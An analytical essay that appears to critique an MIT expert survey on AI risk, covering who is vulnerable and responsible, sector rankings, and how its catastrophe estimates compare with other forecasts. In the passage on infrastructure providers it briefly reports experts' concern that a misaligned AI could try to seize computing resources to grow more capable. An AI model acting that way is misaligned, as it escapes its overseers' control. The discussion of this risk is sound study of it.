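The researchers took their seven types of actor from American and Australian government standards, then adjusted the list after discussion and pilot tests. The table shows the usual range of median ratings, on scales from 1 to 5. A dash means the paper's text gives no clear figure.

| Actor | Definition | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
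| General-purpose AI developer | Creates foundation models usable for many tasks | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Specialized AI developer | Creates AI systems for particular applications or industries | 3–4 | – |
| AI deployer | Puts AI systems into products or services, for its own staff or for customers | – | – |
| AI governance actor | Makes or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines for AI | – | 4–5 |
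| AI infrastructure provider | Supplies computing power, cloud services or data | 2 | – |
| AI user | Uses or relies on AI systems without changing them much | 4–5 | 3 at most |
| Affected stakeholder | Feels the effects of AI decisions or outputs, without necessarily using AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |

The survey's categories are roles, and one company can have several. One expert pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both develop and deploy general-purpose AI. Another wanted an extra category for people such as loan applicants rejected by a bank's AI, although the survey already counted them as affected stakeholders.

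In the survey, vulnerability meant a combination of exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems. Sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer, directly or indirectly, if the risk materialized.

Responsibility in the survey had three parts. Obligation is how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk, capability is whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and causal influence is how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

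Experts gave a single responsibility score, so the data can't show how they weighed duty, ability and causal role. Suppose an expert thinks a regulator has a strong duty to deal with fraud (5), a moderate ability to do so (3) and almost no part in causing it (1). The expert could average these and answer 3, or go by the duty alone and answer 5.

The paper also describes causal influence in two ways. The definition above is about contributing to harm, but the introduction describes an actor that allows harm by failing to act. A regulator that never banned a dangerous product would score low under the first description and high under the second.

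### How the panel rated the actors

Users and affected stakeholders had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. One expert raised their rating of users to "extremely vulnerable" on loss of privacy because users keep entering sensitive data without knowing how companies store it or what companies can infer from it. Affected stakeholders had responsibility ratings of only 2 or 3 for most risks. One expert argued that they have too little power to reduce the risks and that holding them responsible would misplace accountability.

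Experts gave general-purpose AI developers a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and gave governance actors the same for most. Experts wrote that developers make the design choices that shape everything built on their models, and that governments have to protect the public through regulation and enforcement. One compared AI developers to social media platforms, saying that individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

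Experts rated infrastructure providers the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. The exceptions were environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, AI security vulnerabilities, and dangerous capabilities. They also mentioned conflicts over where to build data centres and the possibility that a misaligned AI would try to take over computing resources to become more capable.

Saeri and colleagues are inconsistent about how responsible users and infrastructure providers are. In their results section, they assign users at most moderate responsibility, but in their discussion they assign users, deployers and infrastructure providers "moderate to high" responsibility for many risks. They also describe infrastructure providers' responsibility as comparatively low in the same discussion.

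In its guide to the chart comparing the two ratings, the MIT AI Risk Initiative adds to the confusion by telling readers that longer bars mean stronger agreement. In the paper's version of the chart, bar length shows the median rating, and bold labels mark consensus.

### Why experts agreed more about the extremes

The experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of actor and risk whose median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those whose median was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree about who is highly vulnerable but disagree about those in the middle of the scale.

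Some of this difference may come from the consensus rule, which required a minimum share of experts to give exactly the median answer. That share is more than 50% in the supplement and more than 60% in the main text. Because 5 is the top of the scale, a median of 5 means that more than half the experts answered 5, which meets the supplement's threshold and at least comes close to the main text's. A median of 3 doesn't require more than half to have answered 3. If 30% of experts answer 2, 40% answer 3 and 30% answer 4, every answer is within a point of the median, but the group meets neither threshold.

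The chart captions use a looser rule that leaves out that minimum share. Under this rule, consensus would be harder to reach at the top of the scale, where answers can differ from the median in only one direction. The gap between 81% and 14% would then be stronger evidence that experts really disagreed about the middle ratings.

### Which sectors the panel considered most vulnerable

The researchers adapted their 14 sectors from the North American Industry Classification System, a standard list that governments use for economic statistics. The table lists them in the survey's order, not by rank.

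| Sector | Examples |
|---|---|
| Agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing | Farms, mines, builders, factories |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | Retailers, wholesalers, warehouses, utilities |
| Information | Publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications, data processing |
| Finance and insurance | Banks, insurers, investment firms, payment processors |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | Property managers, equipment rental |
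| Professional and technical services | Law firms, accountants, engineers, IT consultants |
| Scientific research and development | Biotech companies, technology laboratories |
| Management, administrative and support services | Recruitment, cleaning, security, holding companies |
| Education | Schools, universities, tutoring |
| Health care and social assistance | Hospitals, nursing homes, childcare |
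| Arts, entertainment and recreation | Theatres, sports teams, museums, casinos |
| Accommodation, food and other services | Hotels, restaurants, repairs, civic and religious organizations |
| Public administration | Courts, police, government agencies |
| National security | Armed forces |

Experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors overall. Information rated high mainly because of disinformation and loss of privacy, and national security because of dangerous capabilities and the risk of weapons and cyberattacks. Finance was rated most vulnerable to fraud, AI security vulnerabilities and failures of AI systems. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham reports Slattery's view that AI could also amplify market manipulation and that failures in finance could affect the wider economy.

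Health care had a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Accommodation and food, agriculture and manufacturing, and the arts had some of the lowest medians, at 2 to 3.

The survey put IT consultants under professional services and technology laboratories under scientific research. Its "information" category therefore does not mean information technology, although MIT Sloan and the paper's conclusion both call it that.

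Some sectors are so broad that a low rating can mislead. The accommodation and food sector includes charities and other civic groups, and one expert thought this made it much more vulnerable than others had assumed. The expert cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including people who were missing or separated from their families. Power companies are in the same sector as shops, so that sector's rating is a poor guide to how vulnerable the electricity grid is.

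The ranking also partly reflects how much each sector uses AI, because exposure included dependence on AI systems. A sector that adopts AI quickly could move up the ranking before 2030. In their comments, some experts confused harm to a sector with harm caused by it. One considered national security vulnerable partly because AI failures there could have geopolitical consequences, which would affect far more people than just those in the armed forces.

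### Why the authors see a moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else would bear much of the loss. A fully insured driver, for example, may be less careful about where they park.

Saeri and colleagues apply the idea to AI developers. A developer that restricts a dangerous capability, or spends heavily on protecting its model from theft, bears the expense itself and may fall behind its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Each developer therefore has a reason to do less than would be best for society.

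One panel member described an extreme case in which developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the whole economy. If that AI caused human extinction instead, nobody would be left to hold them liable.

Governments could correct these incentives, but the paper warns that competition could also weaken regulation. Developers under pressure may lobby for looser rules or offer to regulate themselves. Developers and governments, the two actors the panel considered most responsible, could then fail together instead of making up for each other's weaknesses.

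The ratings support only part of this argument. They show who the panel thought was vulnerable and responsible, but the researchers did not ask how incentives affect what companies do. The researchers base that part of the argument on economic theory and experts' comments about competition.

The ratings suggest that developers are vulnerable too, with a median of 3 to 4, only about a point below users. Saeri and colleagues attribute this to lawsuits, reputational damage and regulatory action, all of which give a company some reason to be careful. The expert who described the extinction case added that reckless development at one company threatens the employees of every other. But this may not make any one company much more cautious, because slowing down would not protect its staff from a rival's mistake.

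### How other industries deal with the same split

Saeri and colleagues point out that in risk management, the people vulnerable to a harm are normally not the ones responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers can die in a crash, but nobody expects them to inspect the plane. Patients suffer a medicine's side effects, while manufacturers and regulators are responsible for making sure it is safe. According to the paper, these industries manage this split through mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a low public tolerance for risk, but comparable mechanisms for AI are "nascent or absent".

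The split is therefore not a problem in itself. It also isn't very surprising, because affected stakeholders are by definition the people AI affects, and governance actors are those who make or enforce the rules. Panel member Andrew Gamino-Cheong, however, calls the split one of the study's biggest takeaways in TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*.

Liability may work less well for AI than for aviation and medicines. A court has to decide who caused the harm, which is difficult if a model has passed from its developer to a specialized developer, a deployer and a user. Whoever is liable must also be able to pay, and few companies could compensate the victims of a catastrophe as large as those in the survey. Liability could still discourage carelessness that leads to smaller accidents, but preventing catastrophes would depend more on rules that apply before a product is released.

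### Whether a regulator is like a judge

One expert rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for fraud, on the grounds that judges are not responsible for crimes, and accused the majority of a category error. The expert argued that a regulator's job is to make others address a risk, and that if regulators were themselves responsible for it, someone would have to regulate them, and so on without end.

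Courts and elected politicians already hold regulators to account, so the last point is weak. The survey's definition of obligation also includes leading efforts to address a risk, which a regulator does by requiring companies to test their products. For the risk of unequal performance, another expert raised their rating of governance actors to "highly responsible" because only those actors can set binding standards and market incentives had not fixed biased algorithms.

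But the first expert is right that regulators rarely cause the harm, and causal influence was one of the three parts of responsibility. Two people who agreed about what a regulator should do could still rate its responsibility differently, one at 2 and the other at 5. This dispute is largely about what "responsibility" means, and scoring each part separately would have removed much of it.

### Whether a developer is like a knife maker

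An expert who rated discrimination thought users should bear more responsibility than developers of general-purpose AI. The expert argued that if the law held knife makers more responsible for stabbings than the people who commit them, the makers would eventually sell only blunt knives, and attackers would switch to clubs. The expert also argued that nobody can trace a particular case of discrimination to a particular choice of training data.

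The comparison works best for deliberate misuse. For example, another expert wrote that most toxic content comes from users who push a chatbot to produce it. The comparison works less well for discrimination. Someone who stabs another person knows what they are doing, but an employer who uses an AI system to rank job applicants may not know that it favours one group. The developer can often find out more easily, because it can compare results across groups without tracing the cause of each decision.

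Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers can measure whether a safeguard reduces harm, how much it reduces a model's usefulness, and whether people who want to misuse the model switch to another. Those measurements can't determine how much usefulness society should give up to prevent a given amount of harm.

### Whether deployers should come first

Several experts thought the majority put too much responsibility on developers and too little on deployers. On privacy, one argued from experience that the deployer chooses the AI supplier, decides what data to collect and how long to keep it, and is the only actor with a direct relationship with users. The developer can provide safe defaults, but it doesn't control what the deployer sends to the model or promises its customers.

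Experts also made this argument about other risks. An expert on security wrote that attackers exploit the whole system around a model, which the deployer has to protect. On overreliance, another noted that companies can ignore effective safeguards and often have reasons to. A third considered deployers mainly responsible for matching an AI system to a suitable task, but gave developers a higher rating after deciding that developers must explain clearly what their models can and can't do.

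Saeri and colleagues defend the majority view by arguing that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce many risks at once. They compare this to product liability, which holds those closest to the design choices accountable. They also argue that deployers and users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms.

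Both sides can be right about different risks. A hospital that stores patients' conversations with a chatbot can delete them more easily than the model's developer can. But if a terrorist runs a copy of a model on their own computer, there is no responsible deployer to stop them, so the developer's decisions about what the model can do and who can obtain it matter much more. For each risk, studies of past incidents could show who could have prevented them.

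### Whether automation suppliers owe anything to displaced workers

On inequality and unemployment, one expert rejected the idea that a company selling automation must deal with the jobs it replaces. The expert argued that makers of chatbots are not responsible for call centre workers, just as makers of solar cells are not responsible for unemployed coal miners. In the expert's view, the duty to help falls on the employers who adopt the technology, or on governments and unions.

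This expert agrees that somebody should help the workers and disputes only who should do it. Better data could show how many jobs chatbots replace and whether retraining works, but not whether a company should pay for losses caused by a legal product that its customers chose to buy. Two people who accept the same facts will still disagree if one thinks the companies that profit most should share the costs and the other thinks responsibility comes from the decision to dismiss a worker.

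### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Saeri and colleagues describe disputes about vulnerability as "largely empirical" and disputes about responsibility as "largely normative", meaning they depend on values. This is broadly right, but both categories have exceptions.

Some disagreements about vulnerability came from different understandings of the word. One expert objected to rating users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, because the attacks target developers and deployers even if users are harmed as a result. Another wrote that governance actors can't be vulnerable to governance failure, since they have only failed at their jobs. A clearer definition might change these experts' views, but more data about attacks or failed regulations would not.

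Responsibility also depends on facts, because capability and causal influence were two of its three parts. The panel's dispute over infrastructure providers involved both facts and values. One expert thought they could help prevent discrimination by making bias-detection tools cheap and easy to find. Another wanted them to require authentication for sensitive requests between AI agents. The expert who made the knife comparison replied that nobody could hold these companies responsible without giving up privacy entirely.

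Engineers could test whether cheaper tools lead more customers to check for bias, and whether providers can control access without reading customers' data. If some monitoring requires reading that data, people would still have to decide how much privacy to give up. The survey also grouped data suppliers with suppliers of computing power, so experts may have disagreed about infrastructure providers partly because they were thinking of different companies.

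## How the estimates compare with other surveys and forecasts

The MIT panel's percentages are far higher than those from studies that asked about human extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity, and much closer to forecasts about disasters costing around $100 billion. Most of the gap probably comes from how each study defined a catastrophe, though who answered also matters.

### Earlier studies of extreme outcomes

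In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and tried to persuade each other. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported the results and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people, within five years.

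The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe of that size by 2030 was 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. By 2100, the medians were 12% and about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues' introduction attributes the 3% to the tournament's "forecasters", but it was the AI experts' median.

Months of argument hardly narrowed these gaps, so some of the same researchers tried a more intensive approach in 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes how they recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two sides spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an irreversible collapse. The worried group's median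 estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. One of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. So even well-informed people who read each other's arguments closely can disagree more than a hundredfold, and events before 2030 may not do much to settle their disagreement.

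The largest survey is *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, for which Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5%. When they asked about the next 100 years specifically, the median was again 5%, but the mean was 14.4%.

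Some researchers objected to the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If many people who shared his view also declined, the results would overstate how worried the field is. The MIT survey is open to a similar objection because all its questions were about harm.

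### The latest forecasts from experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing survey, which it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. About once a month, it asks computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers for forecasts about AI. It also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The panel started with 339 experts. Unlike the MIT team, the institute did not look specifically for people who work on AI's harms.

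The ninth round, in May and June 2026, covered major risks. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute kept the tournament's definition of a catastrophe and asked for estimates under different assumptions about AI progress. With slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the estimates were 1% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is correct for 2100, but the estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high.

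The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

Both groups also gave "a one-in-four chance" of such an event by 2031. This is probably conditional on the event happening at some point, like the sentence before it. If so, the overall chance by 2031 is a quarter of the 2050 figures, or about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Otherwise, it is 25% for both groups.

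Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a 2026 survey want to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This finding is harder to compare with the MIT results because it is about policy, and someone could hold that view whether they see a 1% risk or a 50% risk.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked national security practitioners whether the chance of an AI catastrophe had reached the highest level they would accept while still pushing for US leadership in AI. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% said it had reached or passed that level. Each person chose their own limit, so the result doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was. IST's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, also signed the MIT paper.

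### What prediction platforms say

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can give a probability, and the site combines the answers into a community forecast. The users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether, by the end of 2024, a G20 country would suffer an infrastructure disaster that cost over $1 billion and was widely blamed on an AI cyberattack. The community forecast was 1%, and no such disaster happened.

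The MIT paper cites a different Metaculus question, on whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a blog post that compares such forecasts, a disaster counts only if the AI system behaves unexpectedly, and not if a human ordered it or if it resulted from negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. The post reported a forecast of 25% in early 2025. The forecast had reached 40% by late 2025, around the time of the MIT survey, according to the list of related questions that Metaculus displayed beside dschwarz and will_aldred's question.

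Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, has a question on whether AI will directly cause at least 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, including through deliberate misuse. This is much closer to the MIT survey's definition. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reported 32% for this question.

The table lists these estimates alongside the MIT result.

| Study | Who answered, and when | What counted | By when | Result |
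|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | Specialists in AI risk, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, for each risk category | September 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 categories; highest 21.5% (means) |
| Persuasion Tournament | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | Experts 0.35%, superforecasters 0.01% |
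| Adversarial collaboration | 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | Worried 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| Survey of AI authors | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date, or within 100 years | 5% |
| LEAP, large catastrophe | Experts, mid-2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.08% with slow AI progress, 1% with rapid |
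| LEAP, smaller disaster | Experts and superforecasters, mid-2026 | One event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Metaculus | Website users, late 2025 | Malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 40% |
| Manifold | Website users, early 2025 | 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage | Before 2030 | 32% |

The results from the tournament, the collaboration, the survey of AI authors and LEAP are medians, which are usually lower than means for questions like these.

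### Whether the results agree "within an order of magnitude"

Saeri and colleagues write that their panel's judgments were "broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms within an order of magnitude", meaning that neither estimate is more than ten times the other. They mention "platforms" but cite only one question, from Metaculus, about malfunctions.

The claim is true for that question, but the test is very easy to pass. It requires an estimate of at least 4%, a tenth of 40%, and the panel's average was at least 5% for every category, even with pragmatic mitigations. All 24 categories would therefore have agreed with Metaculus in this sense, including those that worried experts least.

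The Metaculus question and the panel's estimates also measure different things. The Metaculus question covers any AI malfunction, while each of the panel's estimates covers a single category. Its threshold for deaths is a thousandth of the panel's, but its threshold for financial damage is twice as high. It also excludes misuse, and therefore most of what the panel rated under weapons and cyberattacks or fraud. Some of these differences should make the Metaculus figure higher than the panel's and others should make it lower, so the figures may be similar partly by luck.

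The Manifold question would have been a better comparison, since it uses the same thresholds for deaths and money, has a similar deadline, and doesn't exclude misuse. Its 32% is the probability of any AI catastrophe, so it should be compared with the panel's probability of at least one. The researchers didn't ask for that probability, but the panel's averages imply that it is at least 21.5%, which is compatible with Manifold's 32%.

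Play-money markets such as Manifold are weak evidence. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found that one set of Manifold questions gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000. The first figure can't be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each question had fewer than 15 traders.

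The panel's average of 10% is about 29 times the 0.35% from the tournament's AI experts and a thousand times the 0.01% from its superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote and attribute it to their more lenient definition. That is a fair reason not to treat the tournament as a refutation, but the agreement they report then depends on a single question.

### How much of the gap comes from the definition

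The same experts in LEAP answered questions about disasters of very different sizes, so their answers show the effect of the definition separately from the choice of experts. They put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%, depending on how fast AI progresses. They put the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at about 16%. Changing the definition therefore multiplied their estimate by 16 to 200, which could account for much of the gap between the tournament's results and MIT's.

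The MIT survey's threshold, a million deaths or $100 billion in costs, usually requires far more deaths than LEAP's. Any event that meets it would also meet LEAP's, so one would expect the MIT panel to give a lower estimate than LEAP's experts. Instead, it gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

One likely reason is that some MIT panel members added up losses over five years, whereas LEAP asked about a single event. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show how much adding up years can raise the total. With slow AI progress, the median expert expected the losses Americans report to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Filling in the years between gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026–2030. With rapid progress, the same calculation gives about $240 billion.

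The panel saw roughly a one-in-six chance of a single disaster causing $100 billion in damage or 50 deaths, and it expected ordinary cybercrime to cost well over $100 billion in total. AI would not be responsible for all of that total. The $70 billion difference between the two scenarios is a rough guide to what faster AI progress would add, and it is below the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. But it covers only losses reported to one agency in one country, and AI would also contribute to crime in the slow scenario. If panelists added up losses from separate crimes, that could therefore explain part of their higher estimates.

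The MIT survey also counted harm to democracy and privacy. LEAP's disaster question covered neither, but LEAP asked about democracy separately. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently classified as authoritarian, and LEAP's median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Under rapid AI progress, the experts saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also be classified as authoritarian.

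Even that would be much less severe than the "global democratic collapse" on MIT's severity scale, and LEAP's forecasters gave it 14 years to happen instead of five. This makes the MIT panel's 18% for power centralization look high, at least for raters who were thinking mainly about democracy. Authoritarian lock-in, which the scale also counts as catastrophic, is harder to compare because it depends on whether a regime can ever be removed.

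### Whether forecasters could expect governments to act

The MIT panel assumed business as usual in its main estimates, while forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold predict what will actually happen, taking into account anything governments or companies might do to prevent a disaster.

This difference could be large. In LEAP, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed. The suspension didn't count as a restricted release because the models were already public, but it was hardly business as usual.

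The panel's estimates with pragmatic mitigations may therefore be at least as relevant as the headline ones for comparisons with such forecasts. The highest estimate with mitigations is about 12%, for a single category. The real world will probably fall between the two scenarios.

### How much depends on who answers

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament used the same definition and deadline, so the difference between their estimates shows how much the results depend on who is asked. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about six times theirs for 2100.

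But this difference disappeared for LEAP's smaller disaster, where the superforecasters' estimate was slightly above the experts'. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about extreme outcomes. Both may think AI will probably cause a serious accident some day, but disagree about whether such an accident could go on to kill 800 million people. In their LEAP comments, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one that large could happen.

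The MIT survey's $100 billion threshold is closer to the smaller disaster, so surveying superforecasters instead of specialists might have lowered the headline estimates less than the tournament suggests. It would probably have affected the part of each estimate that concerns mass death more, but the survey didn't separate deaths from financial losses.

LEAP's results can't show whether the MIT survey's partly self-selected specialists were unusually worried, because LEAP's experts come from broader fields and answered different questions. Asking both groups the same questions would test this directly.

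Estimates can also depend heavily on how researchers ask for and combine answers. In their work on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of probabilities. Members of the public have less practice with small probabilities than specialists do, but the MIT survey also asked for percentages, and many of its experts had no forecasting experience.

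The choice of average can affect a group's estimate. Three members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an unintentional biological or chemical disaster at 10%, 2% and 0.8% (Samotsvety, 2024). The group reported 2.6%, using a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one high answer. The ordinary mean, which MIT used, would be 4.3%.

### Whether experts or superforecasters have been more accurate

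Saeri and colleagues concede that the experts they surveyed may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record. Experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters do, but this difference does not show which group is right.

The best evidence comes from the tournament's short-term questions, whose answers are now known. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in overall accuracy between experts and superforecasters. People who worried more about long-term risks were also not noticeably better or worse at predicting near-term events.

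Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, the superforecasters gave a median answer of 2035 and the experts 2030. It happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI ability, the experts gave what happened an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

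This is a reason to take specialists seriously when they predict what AI will be able to do, though its implications for catastrophes are less clear. If AI becomes capable sooner than expected, dangerous capabilities may also arrive sooner, and LEAP's experts gave much higher estimates when they assumed rapid progress. But someone who correctly predicts how quickly AI will learn mathematics could still misjudge how many people will use it to build weapons, or how well governments will respond.

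Nobody can yet tell which group was more accurate about catastrophes. No AI catastrophe on the tournament's scale has happened, as both groups expected. Even if none happens by 2030, that will barely help to choose between 0.01% and 0.35%, since both estimates mean a catastrophe would almost certainly not occur. It would take hundreds of similar forecasts to tell them apart.

The MIT panel's estimates are high enough for the outcome in 2030 to be useful evidence of their accuracy. If none of the 24 categories has caused a catastrophe by then, the panel will look too pessimistic, though not necessarily by much. Because the risks are related, the absence of 18 catastrophes would be weaker evidence than 18 independent results.

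Expectations about AI have also changed since the MIT experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters in LEAP expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. A larger impact can include benefits as well as harm, so a new MIT survey wouldn't necessarily find higher chances of catastrophe. But the change is a reason to read the late 2025 estimates as the experts' views at that time.

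### Why the researchers chose specialists

The researchers chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters couldn't tell 24 technical categories apart. That is a good argument for having specialists rank the risks. A superforecaster with no background in AI would have to read a lot before judging whether multi-agent risks are worse than a lack of robustness, and might end up repeating what the specialists had written.

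The need to know 24 risk categories is a weaker argument for relying on specialists alone for the probabilities. LEAP's superforecasters answered questions about AI disasters, cybercrime and government restrictions without knowing the categories, because each question described a specific event that either will or won't happen. The MIT team could have turned its five or six most severe risks into questions like these and asked superforecasters for estimates after showing them the experts' written reasons. Comparing the two groups' estimates would have shown how much the 10% figures depend on whom the researchers asked, and agreement would have made those figures more convincing.

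## How the estimates compare with harm recorded so far

By December 2026, a quarter of the survey's five-year period had passed without an AI-caused disaster that killed a million people or cost $100 billion. That is too little time to test the panel's percentages, but past losses and the events of 2026 give some idea of how much would have to change for a catastrophe to happen by 2030.

### How often a single disaster costs $100 billion

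At least five natural disasters since 1995 have cost $100 billion or more, not adjusted for inflation: the Kobe earthquake (1995), Hurricane Katrina (2005), the earthquake and tsunami in Japan (2011), and Hurricanes Harvey (2017) and Ian (2022). If such disasters happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is about 55%. None of these five disasters killed a million people, but the COVID-19 pandemic did.

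No cyberattack has come close to causing catastrophic harm. WannaCry, malware that spread around the world in 2017, cost up to an estimated $10 billion, according to *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organization GovAI. An attack on the American power grid could do more damage, but a catastrophic one would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, according to a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarized on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

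The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. For experts who had a single financial disaster in mind, that is more than a third of the chance of a $100 billion earthquake or storm, even though this source has never caused a disaster that large. The record doesn't refute the estimate, because the category also includes mass deaths from weapons and AI may make new kinds of attack possible, but it does mean that the estimate rests almost entirely on changes the experts expect.

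### What cybercrime costs in total

The comparison is very different for experts who added up losses over five years. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including about $200 billion in losses to individuals, another $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses and public bodies, and $100 billion spent on defence.

The 27 other estimates reviewed ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. The highest, from a RAND model, implied losses of about 22% of the world economy. Another RAND model treated all assets as exposed to hackers, including farmland such as cornfields.

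The $500 billion is also rough, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure for businesses starts from a British government survey in which 43% of firms noticed a breach or attack in the past year. About 16% of those firms suffered some damage, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average, or about $726 when averaged across all British firms. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for other incidents, a factor they call a subjective judgement, then scaled the result up to include the public sector and the rest of the world. The British survey had cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so one very expensive attack on a huge employer could have changed the average considerably.

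Saeri and colleagues cite this research as one reason for their $100 billion threshold, but cybercrime as a whole causes more damage than that every year. An expert's estimate therefore depends on how much of the damage they attribute to AI.

AI would have to increase cybercrime costs by only a small percentage to reach the survey's top level of financial harm. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% increase in cybercrime would add $100 billion in a year. To add the same amount over the survey's five years, AI would need to add only $20 billion a year, or 4%. The survey's lower levels of financial harm refer to "direct" losses. If the top level does too, spending on defence and repairs doesn't count, so the baseline falls to about $275 billion a year and AI would have to add about 7%.

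Lukosiute and colleagues write that the data are too incomplete to detect an increase that small directly, because most victims don't report the crime and countries define cybercrime differently. AI could therefore cause a five-year total above $100 billion without anyone being able to prove it. Many people could also believe the total had passed $100 billion when it was well below that.

Individual experts may also have started from poor figures. One wrote that scams in Australia alone cost around $10 billion a year. Australia produces a little under 2% of the world's output, so the GovAI estimate for individuals implies around $3 billion for Australia. The expert's figure is two to three times that, depending on whether it was in Australian or American dollars.

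### How much of a loss to blame on AI

Suppose a gang steals $8 million a year through fraudulent emails, then $10 million a year once it starts using a chatbot to write them. One expert might attribute the whole $10 million to AI because AI was involved. Another might attribute only the $2 million that the gang would not have stolen without AI. The survey gave no rule for choosing between these figures, although Hoffmann and Frase's framework would support the lower one.

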